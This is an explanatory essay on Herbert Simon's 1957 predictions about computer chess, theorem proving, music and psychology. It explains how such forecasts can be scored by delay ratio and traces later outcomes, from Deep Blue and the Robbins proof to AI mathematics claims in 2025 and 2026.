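# The Nobel Prize prediction attributed to Herbert Simon and the track record of early AI forecasts

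## The first AI programs and how a forecast is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do tasks that require thought when people do them. Its founders wrote their first programs in the 1950s, and some of them almost immediately began publishing dated forecasts. Herbert Simon's are the best known. Simon (1916–2001) had a doctorate in political science and taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* credits him, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw with the first model of human and computer problem-solving as a kind of search. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, and he is said to have predicted that a computer would win a Nobel Prize too.

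Simon made his 1957 forecasts in an after-dinner speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon's documented list has four forecasts, on chess, mathematics, music and psychology, and none of them mentions a Nobel Prize. Richard Bellman of the RAND Corporation, who read the article when it was new, also counted four in a letter quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019).

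### What the programs could do by 1957

Simon was extrapolating from a handful of programs, and he knew his own best. According to Simon's *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell moved to Pittsburgh early in 1955 to write a chess program, but the project shifted to geometry and then to logic. The result was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs. By 15 December 1955, its makers had it working as a hand simulation, with people stepping through the instructions. It ran on RAND's Johnniac computer in the summer of 1956.

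The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to put mathematical logic on a systematic footing. The theorems belong to the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A textbook proof starts from axioms and derives the theorem, but the Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem. It looked for a statement that implied the theorem, then for one that implied that statement, and so on until it reached an axiom or something already proved. For example, if it was trying to prove Q and already had "if P then Q", it would next try to prove P.

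According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of the program's proofs was more elegant than theirs. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the results with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish a paper co-written by a machine.

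Working backwards does not by itself keep the search small, because each target may have many possible predecessors, and each of those may have many more. The program therefore used heuristic search, trying only the options that rules of thumb marked as promising. Simon describes "heuristic" as "the art of guided search". Newell had encountered the idea at Stanford in the classes of George Polya, a mathematician who studied how people discover proofs.

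Heuristic search gives up the guarantee of an answer in exchange for speed, as an anagram shows. The letters A, D, E, H, R and T can be arranged in 720 orders, and someone looking for an English word could write out all of them. It is quicker to guess that T and H stand together, in that order, as they often do in English. Treating TH as a single letter leaves five things to arrange, which makes 120 orders. Writing those out takes a sixth of the work and finds "thread" and "dearth", but a solver who needs "hatred" will go through all 120 without finding it.

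Simon and his colleagues cared far more about the method than about the theorems. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957) wrote in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* that they had devised the program to learn how anyone can solve difficult problems, such as proving theorems, discovering scientific laws from data, playing chess and understanding English prose. Forty years later Simon still held that finding a proof is "much like discovering anything else, a process of selective search". In the summer of 1957, a few months before the banquet, he and Newell had found a second mechanism in the record of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems. The solver compares the current state with the goal, picks an operation that usually reduces that kind of difference, applies it and repeats the process. They built this mechanism into a program called the General Problem Solver.

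Simon and Newell accepted that premise about search, so they could treat the 38 theorems as evidence about chess and music. In a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, they wrote that the way was open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind". A reader who doubts the premise sees only a program that proved elementary results which two people had proved decades before.

The other impressive demonstration was a checkers program. Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer at IBM, had one running in 1952. In 1955 he finished a version that learned, and he showed it on television on 24 February 1956. Checkers also had too many possibilities to search completely. In the *IBM Journal* in July 1959, Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. So his program looked a few moves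 ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features, such as which side had more pieces (a king counted for one and a half ordinary men). It then worked back from those scores, assuming that each player would choose the move best for himself.

Samuel's checkers program learned in two ways. In the first, it stored positions with their scores and looked them up later; by 1959 it had kept about 53,000. In the second, two copies of the program played each other, and one adjusted its weights while the other's stayed fixed. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of machine play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. But he rated the version that stored positions only a "rather better-than-average novice", and after 28 games the version that adjusted its weights still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

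Chess was further behind, although people had thought about it longer. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) had explained how a general-purpose computer might play chess, though he conceded that the question was perhaps of no practical importance. Alan Turing worked through a chess program by hand. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* describe its play as "aimless" and record a loss to a weak player. In 1951 Dietrich Prinz wrote a program that solved only mate-in-two problems, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

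Five years later, scientists at Los Alamos got their half-ton MANIAC computer to play a simplified form of chess. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023) describes the game, which used a six-by-six board and had no bishops or castling. MANIAC took about 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side. Ordinary chess would have taken it about two hours a move, and the machine broke down about every five hours. According to the UC Irvine notes, it beat weak players, and according to a photograph caption at the Computer History Museum, average players beat it easily; both accounts may well be true.

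On the night of the banquet, the best chess program played at about a beginner's level. A team under Alex Bernstein at IBM had written it in about 1957, and it was the first to play the whole game. According to History of Information, it could defeat an inexperienced opponent. UC Irvine rates it higher, as a "passable amateur". Simon's own group had no chess program until 1958.

### Scoring a forecast

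McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which also contained a forecast. They asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956 to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if well-chosen scientists worked on them together for a summer. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small, but said the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

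John McCarthy wrote in 2006 that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI had not come true at Dartmouth. But the Logic Theorist first ran on a computer that same summer, and proving theorems was surely a problem reserved for humans, though Newell, Shaw and Simon had worked out the design months earlier and elsewhere. The forecast was also conditional on the scientists working together for a summer. By McCarthy's account, the participants came at different times, stayed for different lengths of time and kept to their own research, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid only half of what he had asked for. The forecast's wording therefore allows a reader to call it right, wrong or untested.

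To avoid such arguments, a scorer has to settle a few things before looking at the outcome, starting with the forecaster's exact words. Copies of the 1957 predictions can be two steps removed from the journal article. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, posted them to a mailing list from Alan Bundy's teaching notes, which quoted the article.

Retellings also change outcomes. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes Nealey as the Connecticut state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the nation. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose account is reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, checked the records and found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and that no recognized master had ever won it. Nealey also won the rematch, with one win and five draws, and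 in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. Yet when Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding council had turned down his checkers research, an official still began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. The 1962 game does not fulfill the forecast "a computer will beat a checkers champion", because Nealey was not yet a champion.

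Once the wording of a forecast is established, scoring it requires a horizon, which is the time between when the forecast was made and the date it names. It also requires a resolution criterion, which is the observable event that settles whether the forecast came true. "A machine will play good chess" names no such event, while "A machine will beat the reigning champion in a match" does, though somebody must still decide how many games make a match.

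Each forecast gets one of four verdicts: it came true on time, it came true late, it is unresolved because the event has not happened yet (even if the forecast date passed long ago), or it is too vague to judge. The Dartmouth sentence has a horizon of about a year but no resolution criterion, so it is too vague to judge.

Optimistic forecasts about AI are harder to prove wrong than pessimistic ones. In his letter to the editor, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), Bellman jokingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The advice is sound, because a prediction that a machine will do something can always come true later, while a single counterexample refutes the claim that no machine ever will. Adding a date removes some of the optimist's protection, since the prediction can then be late.

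How late is a matter of proportion, and the delay ratio measures it:

delay ratio = (time from the forecast to the event) ÷ (horizon)

Suppose an engineer forecasts in 1960 that within ten years a machine will umpire a professional tennis match with no human official on the court. The horizon is 10 years. If the first such match takes place in 1985, the event took 25 years, and the delay ratio is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5. The ratio would be 0.8 if the first match took place in 1968, and 1 if it took place in 1970. If no such match has taken place by 2026, the forecast is unresolved, and we know only that the ratio exceeds 6.6, a lower bound that rises by 0.1 each year.

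For the same delay, this measure penalizes short-range forecasts more than long-range ones. An event that arrives five years late gets a ratio of 6 if the horizon was one year and 1.25 if it was twenty. Averages can also mislead when some forecasts are unresolved. Suppose an engineer made three forecasts, with ratios of 1, 2.5 and "more than 6.6". Leaving out the last because it has no final value gives an average of 1.75, which makes the engineer look more accurate by dropping the worst forecast. The median of all three is safer because it is 2.5 whatever the third ratio turns out to be.

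None of this shows how confident the engineer should have been. Judging that requires measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about seventy of them occur. Calibration can't be measured if the forecaster writes only that something "will" happen, because there is no stated probability to compare with the outcomes.

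When a forecaster gives no probabilities, a record of misses can't show how overconfident they were. If a forecaster was 95 percent sure of each of four independent forecasts, the chance of missing all four was 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, and four misses would suggest serious overconfidence. At 50 percent each, the chance was one in 16. At 25 percent each, it was 0.75⁴, or nearly one in three, and the misses would not discredit the forecaster. Independence is also a generous assumption. The items on Simon's 1957 list rely on a single premise, that discovery is selective search. Forecasts that share a premise tend to succeed or fail together, so four of them provide less evidence than four independent ones.

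## The 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke to an audience of operations researchers, who use mathematics to help run organizations, such as by working out how much stock a warehouse should hold or in what order a factory should do its jobs. He told them that their methods did not yet apply to most of the decisions managers make. His reasoning relied on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, according to Conversable Economist, an economics blog that reprints long passages of the address. A problem is well-structured if someone can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with a known technique that is practical to compute. All other problems are ill-structured.

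A problem could be ill-structured because its elements were not numbers (an executive drafting a sick-leave policy "is searching for words"), because nobody could state the goal exactly, as with the quality of a school system, or because no workable algorithm existed. Simon thought most practical problems lacked a workable algorithm. As a result, operations research had helped the production-scheduling clerk more than the vice-president.

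Chess has exact rules and an exact goal, but it still lacks a workable algorithm. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in the Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) estimated that a typical position allows about 30 moves and that a game lasts about 80 half-moves (one player's turn each). A complete search would have to reach 30⁸⁰ final positions, or roughly 10¹¹⁸. So a program that played chess well would show that machines could handle at least one kind of ill-structured problem. Simon claimed in the address that researchers now had "the elements of a theory" of how to handle such problems by heuristic search.

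Simon called his assertions very strong and warned that successful programs were "still very few". His main example was the Logic Theorist. He also cited a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letters O and A apart, and a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. Other examples were a checkers program that played "a pretty fair game" and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music that "a competent judge" had told him was interesting. On chess, he could say only that several machines had been programmed with the rudiments.

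Then came the forecasts. Within ten years, Simon said:

1. A digital computer will "be the world's chess champion", unless the rules keep it out.
2. A digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

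Simon also predicted that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date, so nobody can judge whether the forecast was accurate.

Simon usually gets the credit or the blame for the predictions, but he and Newell joked in the published abstract that the voice was Jacob's and the hands were Esau's. They also answered Bellman's letter together, in *Letter to the Editor* (Simon and Newell, 1958). By their summary, Bellman thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

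Ten years was not an unusual forecast for chess. In the issue dated the day after the banquet, the chess columnist of The Spectator (1957) reported a friend's estimate that in ten years a machine would make "mincemeat" of him, though beating a magazine's chess columnist is much easier than beating the world champion.

### Ten years of selective search

Simon's group wrote its chess program with Shaw at RAND, on the Johnniac computer that had run the Logic Theorist. They wanted the program to play as people do, so it could not examine every possible line of play.

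A selective program was attractive because it could look much further ahead for the same work, provided that the moves it kept included the right one. A program that considers all 30 moves at each turn reaches 30⁴ positions, or 810,000, when it looks four half-moves ahead. One that considers only seven reaches 7⁴, or 2,401. At eight half-moves, the numbers are about 656 billion and 5.8 million.

Newell and Simon described the parts from which programmers built such a player, though no single program had all of them. Move generators proposed moves with some recognizable purpose, such as defending a piece under attack. A second rule set how many of these to pursue. The program followed each line until the position was quiet, perhaps because neither side could capture anything, then scored it. It chose a move by working back from the scores, as Samuel's checkers program did. Some programs stopped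 as soon as they found a move that was good enough.

Evidence from human players gave Simon and Newell good reason to think this was the right approach. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked players from club level up to grandmaster to think aloud over a position. Newell and Simon found no evidence in his work that a player looked at more than about a hundred positions in fifteen minutes, and they thought the true figure could be at most double that. The stronger players did not search more than the weaker ones but differed from them in memory: a grandmaster could reconstruct a position perfectly after looking at it for a few seconds.

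Evidence also came from programs. One that Simon had helped write looked only for forced checkmates, and it first tried the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. In a position from one of Edward Lasker's games, it found a mate eight moves deep after examining 52 branches. The result is impressive, but a player attacking the king can force the opponent's replies, which neither player can do for most of a chess game.

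The program that played whole games was poor. When Doug Stewart interviewed Simon for *Omni* magazine in June 1994 and asked how well it had played, Simon answered "Not well" and conceded that a ten-year-old had beaten it ("a pretty bright one, I should add"). Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, had laughed at the prediction. In a memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he says he knew too much about chess to take it seriously, since he saw nothing in the program that resembled master play and the program had never entered a tournament. Berliner remembers the prediction as resting on this program, but that can't be quite right, because Simon's group had not finished it when he made the prediction.

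Newell and Simon wrote in 1964, seven years into Simon's ten-year forecast, that several chess programs had appeared between 1957 and 1959, followed by "a period of relative quiescence". They thought the best program so far was probably one that Alan Kotok had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1962. It sometimes did well against quite good players if they gave it a large advantage, such as playing without their queen.

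The next real advance also came from MIT. Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues described Mac Hack Six in 1967, and Marsland (1990), in *A Short History of Computer Chess*, judged it clearly better than every earlier program and than most casual players. It beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI. It owed its strength to better judgement of positions, better ordering of the moves it tried, and a table of values for positions it had already seen. Speed contributed little, since by UC Irvine's figures Kotok's program examined 1,100 positions a minute, or about 18 a second, and Mac Hack examined about 10 a second. On this evidence Simon's approach was working, because a program that looked at fewer positions was playing better chess.

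Mac Hack was still far from champion level. It played 18 games in four amateur tournaments, winning three, drawing three and losing twelve. That was roughly the state of the art in November 1967, when the prediction's ten-year period ended.

### Levy's bet and the Fredkin Prize

The failed prediction did not make other researchers much more cautious. At a conference party in 1968, John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion, and told him that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not. He was earning £895 a year at the time, according to Chess.com's *The History of Computer Chess*. Donald Michie, an AI researcher and the party's host, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the stake later more than doubled when Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of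 the University of California joined in.

McCarthy kept Simon's time frame, lowered the target from the world champion to a strong national player, and had eleven more years of evidence, but he still lost the bet. Levy later wrote that until 1977 there had seemed "no point" in playing a formal match, because no program was good enough. In late August 1978 he played Chess 4.7, running on a Control Data Cyber 176 supercomputer, in Toronto. He drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the final score as 3.5–1.5. In a letter of February 1979, Levy reported that three of the four losers, McCarthy, Michie and Papert, had paid promptly.

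McCarthy said at the party that a program could beat Levy, and ten years later one did, in a single game. The bet, however, was about a match. McCarthy's forecast came true almost exactly on time if one game is enough. If it takes a match, the forecast came true in December 1989, when Deep Thought, a machine built at Carnegie Mellon, beat Levy in all four of their games. That was about 21 years after the party, a delay ratio of 2.1.

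Levy predicted the outcome better than the professors did. In 1973 he wrote that he would clearly win, even if the bet ran for longer. He was still unbeaten in a match in 1988, when a second decade would have ended. Levy was a chess player with a good deal of money at stake, and he only had to judge how far the programs were from his own level, which is easier than judging how fast they would improve, as McCarthy had to.

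Carnegie Mellon's Fredkin Prize, set up in about 1980, provided a public test of progress toward a computer chess champion. It had three levels. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won $5,000 for Belle, the first machine to play at master level, and the five graduate students who built Deep Thought won $10,000 in 1989 for reaching the level of an international master. The last $100,000 was for the first computer to beat a world champion. This was a clearer test than Simon's 1957 wording, which left people to argue over what would count as being champion. The two lower levels also let observers track the field's progress before the final prize was won.

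### How the champion lost

The programs that reached those levels had mostly given up Simon's kind of selective search. In 1950 Shannon had distinguished two types of program. Type A examines every move to a fixed depth, and Type B examines only the promising ones. Many programmers preferred Type B for years because it seemed the intelligent choice. But a rule of thumb that discarded 25 moves out of 30 would sooner or later discard the winning one, and a single such mistake can lose a game.

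According to Marsland, the chess program Blitz began with selective search, but the time this saved often wasn't worth the risk. When its makers got access to a Cray supercomputer, they switched to exhaustive search, and the program, renamed Cray Blitz, won the 1983 world computer championship. Belle had won the same title in 1980 by beating a program called Chaos in a playoff. Marsland thought Belle's win was perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge, an idea that AI researchers had been slow to accept. Awit, a selective program from the University of Alberta, never placed higher than a tie for second.

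Full search became practical partly because of a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level, and the first reply it examines to a second move wins the opponent a rook. It can skip the other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. Unlike a rule of thumb, this shortcut never changes the answer. According to UC Irvine, it roughly doubles the length of the move sequences that a program can examine, and Newell, Shaw and Simon were among the people who introduced it. They helped make full search strong even though their group was the most committed to selective search.

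The rest came from hardware. Deep Thought had a chip dedicated to generating chess moves, and it examined about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. World champion Garry Kasparov then beat it decisively. When a French magazine asked him in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world champion, he said "Ridiculous!", in the translation on Chess History's *Chess and Computers* page. Bellman had advised forecasters never to make this sort of negative prediction.

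Part of the Deep Thought team moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990 and built Deep Blue, which could search 100 to 200 million positions a second. On 11 May 1997 it won a six-game match against Kasparov, which Barbara Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane shared the last of the Fredkin prize money that July, the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

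From the banquet to the end of the match was 39 and a half years. In round numbers:

delay ratio = 40 ÷ 10 = 4

The forecast came true late if beating the champion counts as becoming champion. Strictly, it doesn't, because the match was not for the title and Kasparov was still champion after losing it. Even his claim to the title was open to dispute, because he had broken with the official federation in 1993, an episode that Dr. Dobb's mentions in its history of the game. No computer has held the title, so on the strictest reading the forecast is unresolved, with a ratio already above 6.8. But if the rules are what has kept computers out, Simon's own exception applies and there is nothing to score. Hardly anyone reads the forecast so strictly. His listeners surely took him to mean that a machine would play better than any person, and a ratio of 4 is the fair score for that.

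At three minutes a move, Deep Blue would examine 18 billion positions or more, while a human grandmaster, by Newell and Simon's estimate, examines about a hundred. They had written in 1964 that a program searching even thousands of positions was "almost certainly proceeding quite differently from humans", and Deep Blue searched millions of times more than that. Simon gave Stewart a partial answer, saying that the machines of 1994, fast as they were, still needed "tremendous selectivity" to avoid having to look at 10²⁰ positions. That is true, but Simon had set out to explain how a player can manage with about a hundred, which is a very different achievement.

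This makes the chess result weaker evidence for the rest of the 1957 predictions. Simon expected a computer champion because he thought he had found how people solve problems, and he expected the same discovery to produce theorems and music. A machine that wins by searching billions of positions supports the chess forecast but gives much less support to the theory behind it, because few of the ill-structured problems in Simon's address have exact rules and a score that a chip can compute.

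### Simon's explanation for the delay

When Stewart asked Simon in 1994 about AI researchers' rosy predictions, Simon replied, "Starting with mine." He said his other three predictions had come true within the ten years. On chess, he admitted an error "by a factor of four", which is the delay ratio. His "alibi" was that he had found the field so exciting that he expected far more people to work on computer chess than did.

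The early record supports his account of the facts. The "relative quiescence" that he and Newell described in 1964 began about two years after the address. They reported it three years before the forecast was due, when they had no failed prediction to excuse. The first public tournament for chess programs, which Monroe Newborn organized in 1970, still drew only eight entrants.

It is much less clear that more effort would have produced a champion by 1967. Program ratings give a rough idea of the progress required. ChessBase reports that they rose from about 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000 some fifty years later, an average gain of about 52 points a year. At that steady rate, programs would have reached 2800, about Kasparov's level, in 1997. To get there by 1967, programs that started well below 1400 would have had to gain over 140 points a year for ten years, nearly three times the pace that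 the field kept up once it had annual tournaments, prize money and corporate sponsors. This estimate is crude, because progress was faster in some years than others and ratings above human level come from programs playing one another, but it suggests that Simon's prediction would have required much more than a few extra research groups.

The size of the teams also counts against Simon. Five graduate students built Deep Thought, and three people shared the prize for Deep Blue. IBM's money was a kind of effort, but it mostly bought speed. The number of positions searched per second rose at least ten-million-fold between Mac Hack and Deep Blue, and hiring more people in 1960 could not have produced that increase.

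Each extra half-move of depth multiplies the size of a full search by 30, so a computer ten million times faster can search only a little under five half-moves deeper, or about nine with alpha-beta pruning. Those extra half-moves made much of the difference between a program that lost to amateurs and one that beat Kasparov. If full search was the only way to win the title, no number of researchers could have produced a champion by 1967.

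Simon could argue that brute force wasn't the only way, and that with enough work selective search would have produced a champion on slow machines. Mac Hack is some evidence for this. Berliner, who went to Carnegie Mellon in 1969 and wrote his thesis on making a computer analyse chess in the human style, came to disagree. He wrote that programmers had no method for making a machine learn as people do, so they would have been adjusting the rules by hand forever, and he saw "really no hope" for a program of that kind before neural networks that could learn. He also doubted that anyone would try again after brute force had succeeded, and the experiment that might have vindicated Simon never took place. Lack of effort probably explains some of the delay, but Simon's larger error was to think that the method he already had would be enough.

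Berliner remembered Simon telling him in private that science needs such predictions because they motivate a field to pursue important goals. This is hard to reconcile with Simon's other defence, because if he made the prediction partly to draw people into computer chess, then by his own account in 1994 it didn't work.

Simon's correction was much better than his original prediction. "It'll take 40 years, not 10," he told Stewart in 1994, which counted from 1957 gives 1997, the year of the match. When he said this, Kasparov had already beaten Deep Thought easily and still thought himself safe. But the new forecast was far easier to make. Machines had been beating grandmasters for six years, and Marsland and Schaeffer had written in 1990 that Kasparov's defeat might be only a few years away. Simon could now extrapolate from programs that were already most of the way to the champion's level,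 whereas in 1957 he had to guess how a field with almost no working programs would develop over a decade.

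## The 1957 predictions about theorems, music and psychology

Simon told Stewart that his other three predictions had come true on time, though he allowed that someone could quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, later asked him for the source of the chess prediction. In their exchange of emails, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons.

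When he spoke to Stewart, Simon was restating forecasts that he had made more than 36 years earlier, and his wording had changed.

| Subject | As published in 1958 | As Simon put it in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem" |
| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music as "possessing considerable aesthetic value" | A computer would compose "music of aesthetic interest" |
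| Psychology | Most theories will be computer programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | Most theories would be computer programs |

Leaving out the second half of the psychology forecast works against him, because that half made the forecast much easier to satisfy. The other two changes help him a good deal. Without the words "discover" and "new", the forecast about mathematics requires only a proof of a more important theorem than those the Logic Theorist had already proved.

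### An important new theorem

Simon did not tell Stewart which theorem he had in mind. The best candidate from the ten years his prediction covered came from the Applied Logic Corporation in Princeton, which built a series of five programs called SAM, for "semi-automated mathematics". *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) describes the fifth. A mathematician typed in axioms, and the program derived consequences from them, simplified them where it could and discarded the trivial ones. The remaining formulas appeared on a screen that the program updated every second. With a light pen, the mathematician could stop the process, add an axiom or delete a formula that seemed a distraction.

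The theorem concerns lattices. In a lattice, any two elements have a join, which is the smallest element that contains both, and a meet, which is the largest element that both contain. If the lattice has a bottom element 0 and a top element 1, a complement of *a* is an element whose join with *a* is 1 and whose meet with *a* is 0. An element can have many complements. For example, a point in a plane, the lines through it and the plane itself form a lattice, with the point as 0 and the plane as 1. Any two different lines meet only in the point and together span the plane, so each line is a complement of every other.

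A mathematician named Bumcrot had left a question open about a family of lattices called modular. Suppose that *a* and *b* have exactly one complement each, and that their join (*a* ∨ *b*) and their meet (*a* ∧ *b*) have complements too. Must those also be unique? SAM derived a formula that answers the question. If (*a* ∨ *b*)′ is any complement of the join, then

(*a* ∨ *b*)′ = *x* ∧ *y*

where *x* is a complement of *a* and *y* is a complement of *b*. Since *a* and *b* have only one complement each, there is only one possible *x* and one possible *y*, so the join has only one complement. The same argument with joins and meets exchanged deals with the meet.

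The program proved this formula without being asked for it. The mathematician at the screen was steering the program towards results that Bumcrot had already proved, with some hope of attacking the open question later, when he noticed that the formula settled that question. He had tried the problem before without seeing the key steps. But the program had no way to identify this formula as more important than the others on its list. Bennett and colleagues named the formula SAM's Lemma and credited the theorem that follows from it to "Oglesby, SAM V". Francis Oglesby was a member of their staff.

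Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* dates the episode to 1966, a year before Simon's deadline. The result was new, and a machine had proved the hard part of it. Whether the machine also discovered it depends on what Simon meant. In the address he said that the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs", which SAM certainly did. But to "discover *and* prove" a theorem, a machine presumably has to find the statement as well as the proof, and here the program produced the statement while a person recognized it. The larger obstacle is the theorem's importance, since an audience in 1957 would not have pictured a minor question about lattices. Bennett and colleagues themselves called their success a "rudimentary demonstration" of what people and machines could do together.

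The four-colour theorem, by contrast, was famous. It says that any map on a plane can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same one. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to 1,476 cases and using a computer to work through them. There was serious discussion of whether this counted as a proof, and the journal's editors wanted a second, independently written program to check the result. Beeson is right not to count it towards Simon's forecast, since people supplied the idea of the proof and the computer did the calculation.

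Twenty years later a machine found the idea. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and mathematicians want to know how few equations it can rest on. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins, at Harvard, proposed three. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + stands for "or" and n for "not", the equation is easy to confirm. The hard part was proving that the rest of Boolean algebra follows from these three equations alone, which Robbins could not do. The logician Alfred Tarski also worked on the problem, included it in a book and gave it to students and visitors, according to *breakthrough in AI*, a 1996 online summary of the New York Times report.

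In the early 1980s S. Winker showed by hand, with some insight from theorem-proving programs, that to solve the problem it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave this remaining step to his program EQP on 2 October 1996. EQP assumed that no such pair existed, looked for a contradiction, and found one after eight days, in a proof only fifteen lines long. McCune had left the job running in the background, and nobody noticed until the next day that it had finished.

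EQP also supports Simon's reasoning more than Deep Blue did, because it used heuristic search as he described it. To combine two equations, the program must make parts of them match by substituting for their variables, and because the order and grouping of terms don't matter, the number of ways to do this can be enormous. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which allows 1,044,569 substitutions. McCune's rule of thumb kept 139 of them, so EQP could in principle miss a proof that existed.

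Beeson considered the forecast fulfilled when the New York Times put the story on its front page that December. EQP's run ended just under 39 years after the banquet, a delay ratio of 3.9. Sullivan, more cautiously, thought the Robbins proof was the closest match he could think of, but pointed out that the program had not discovered the theorem, since Robbins had stated it sixty years before. According to the online summary, the theorem's importance is also open to doubt because the problem lies on the fringe between mathematics and logic. Hurd, however, calls it the first case of a computer finding a checkable proof of something mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

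### Machine-written mathematics since 2025

The Robbins proof changed little for most mathematicians. When Beeson was writing a few years later, computers had been the first to prove fewer than 100 theorems, and he thought it would be a long time before a computer produced a five-hundred-page proof that answered a famous question. In 2024 Avigad wrote in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* that automated reasoning had still had "almost no impact on mathematics to date". He expected that to change, partly because of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

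The change began in October 2025 with a mistaken claim. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The theorems were real and some may have been important, but they were not new, as Simon's prediction required.

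Better evidence came in 2026. In May OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. According to Quartz (2026), its ten results concern problems that had each been open for at least ten years, and OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten. The proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

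In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a much bigger problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can ever break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and that another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean.

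Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, treated the problem as solved, while International Business Times stressed that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. OpenAI said it had started work after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a related problem. The mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had seen their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

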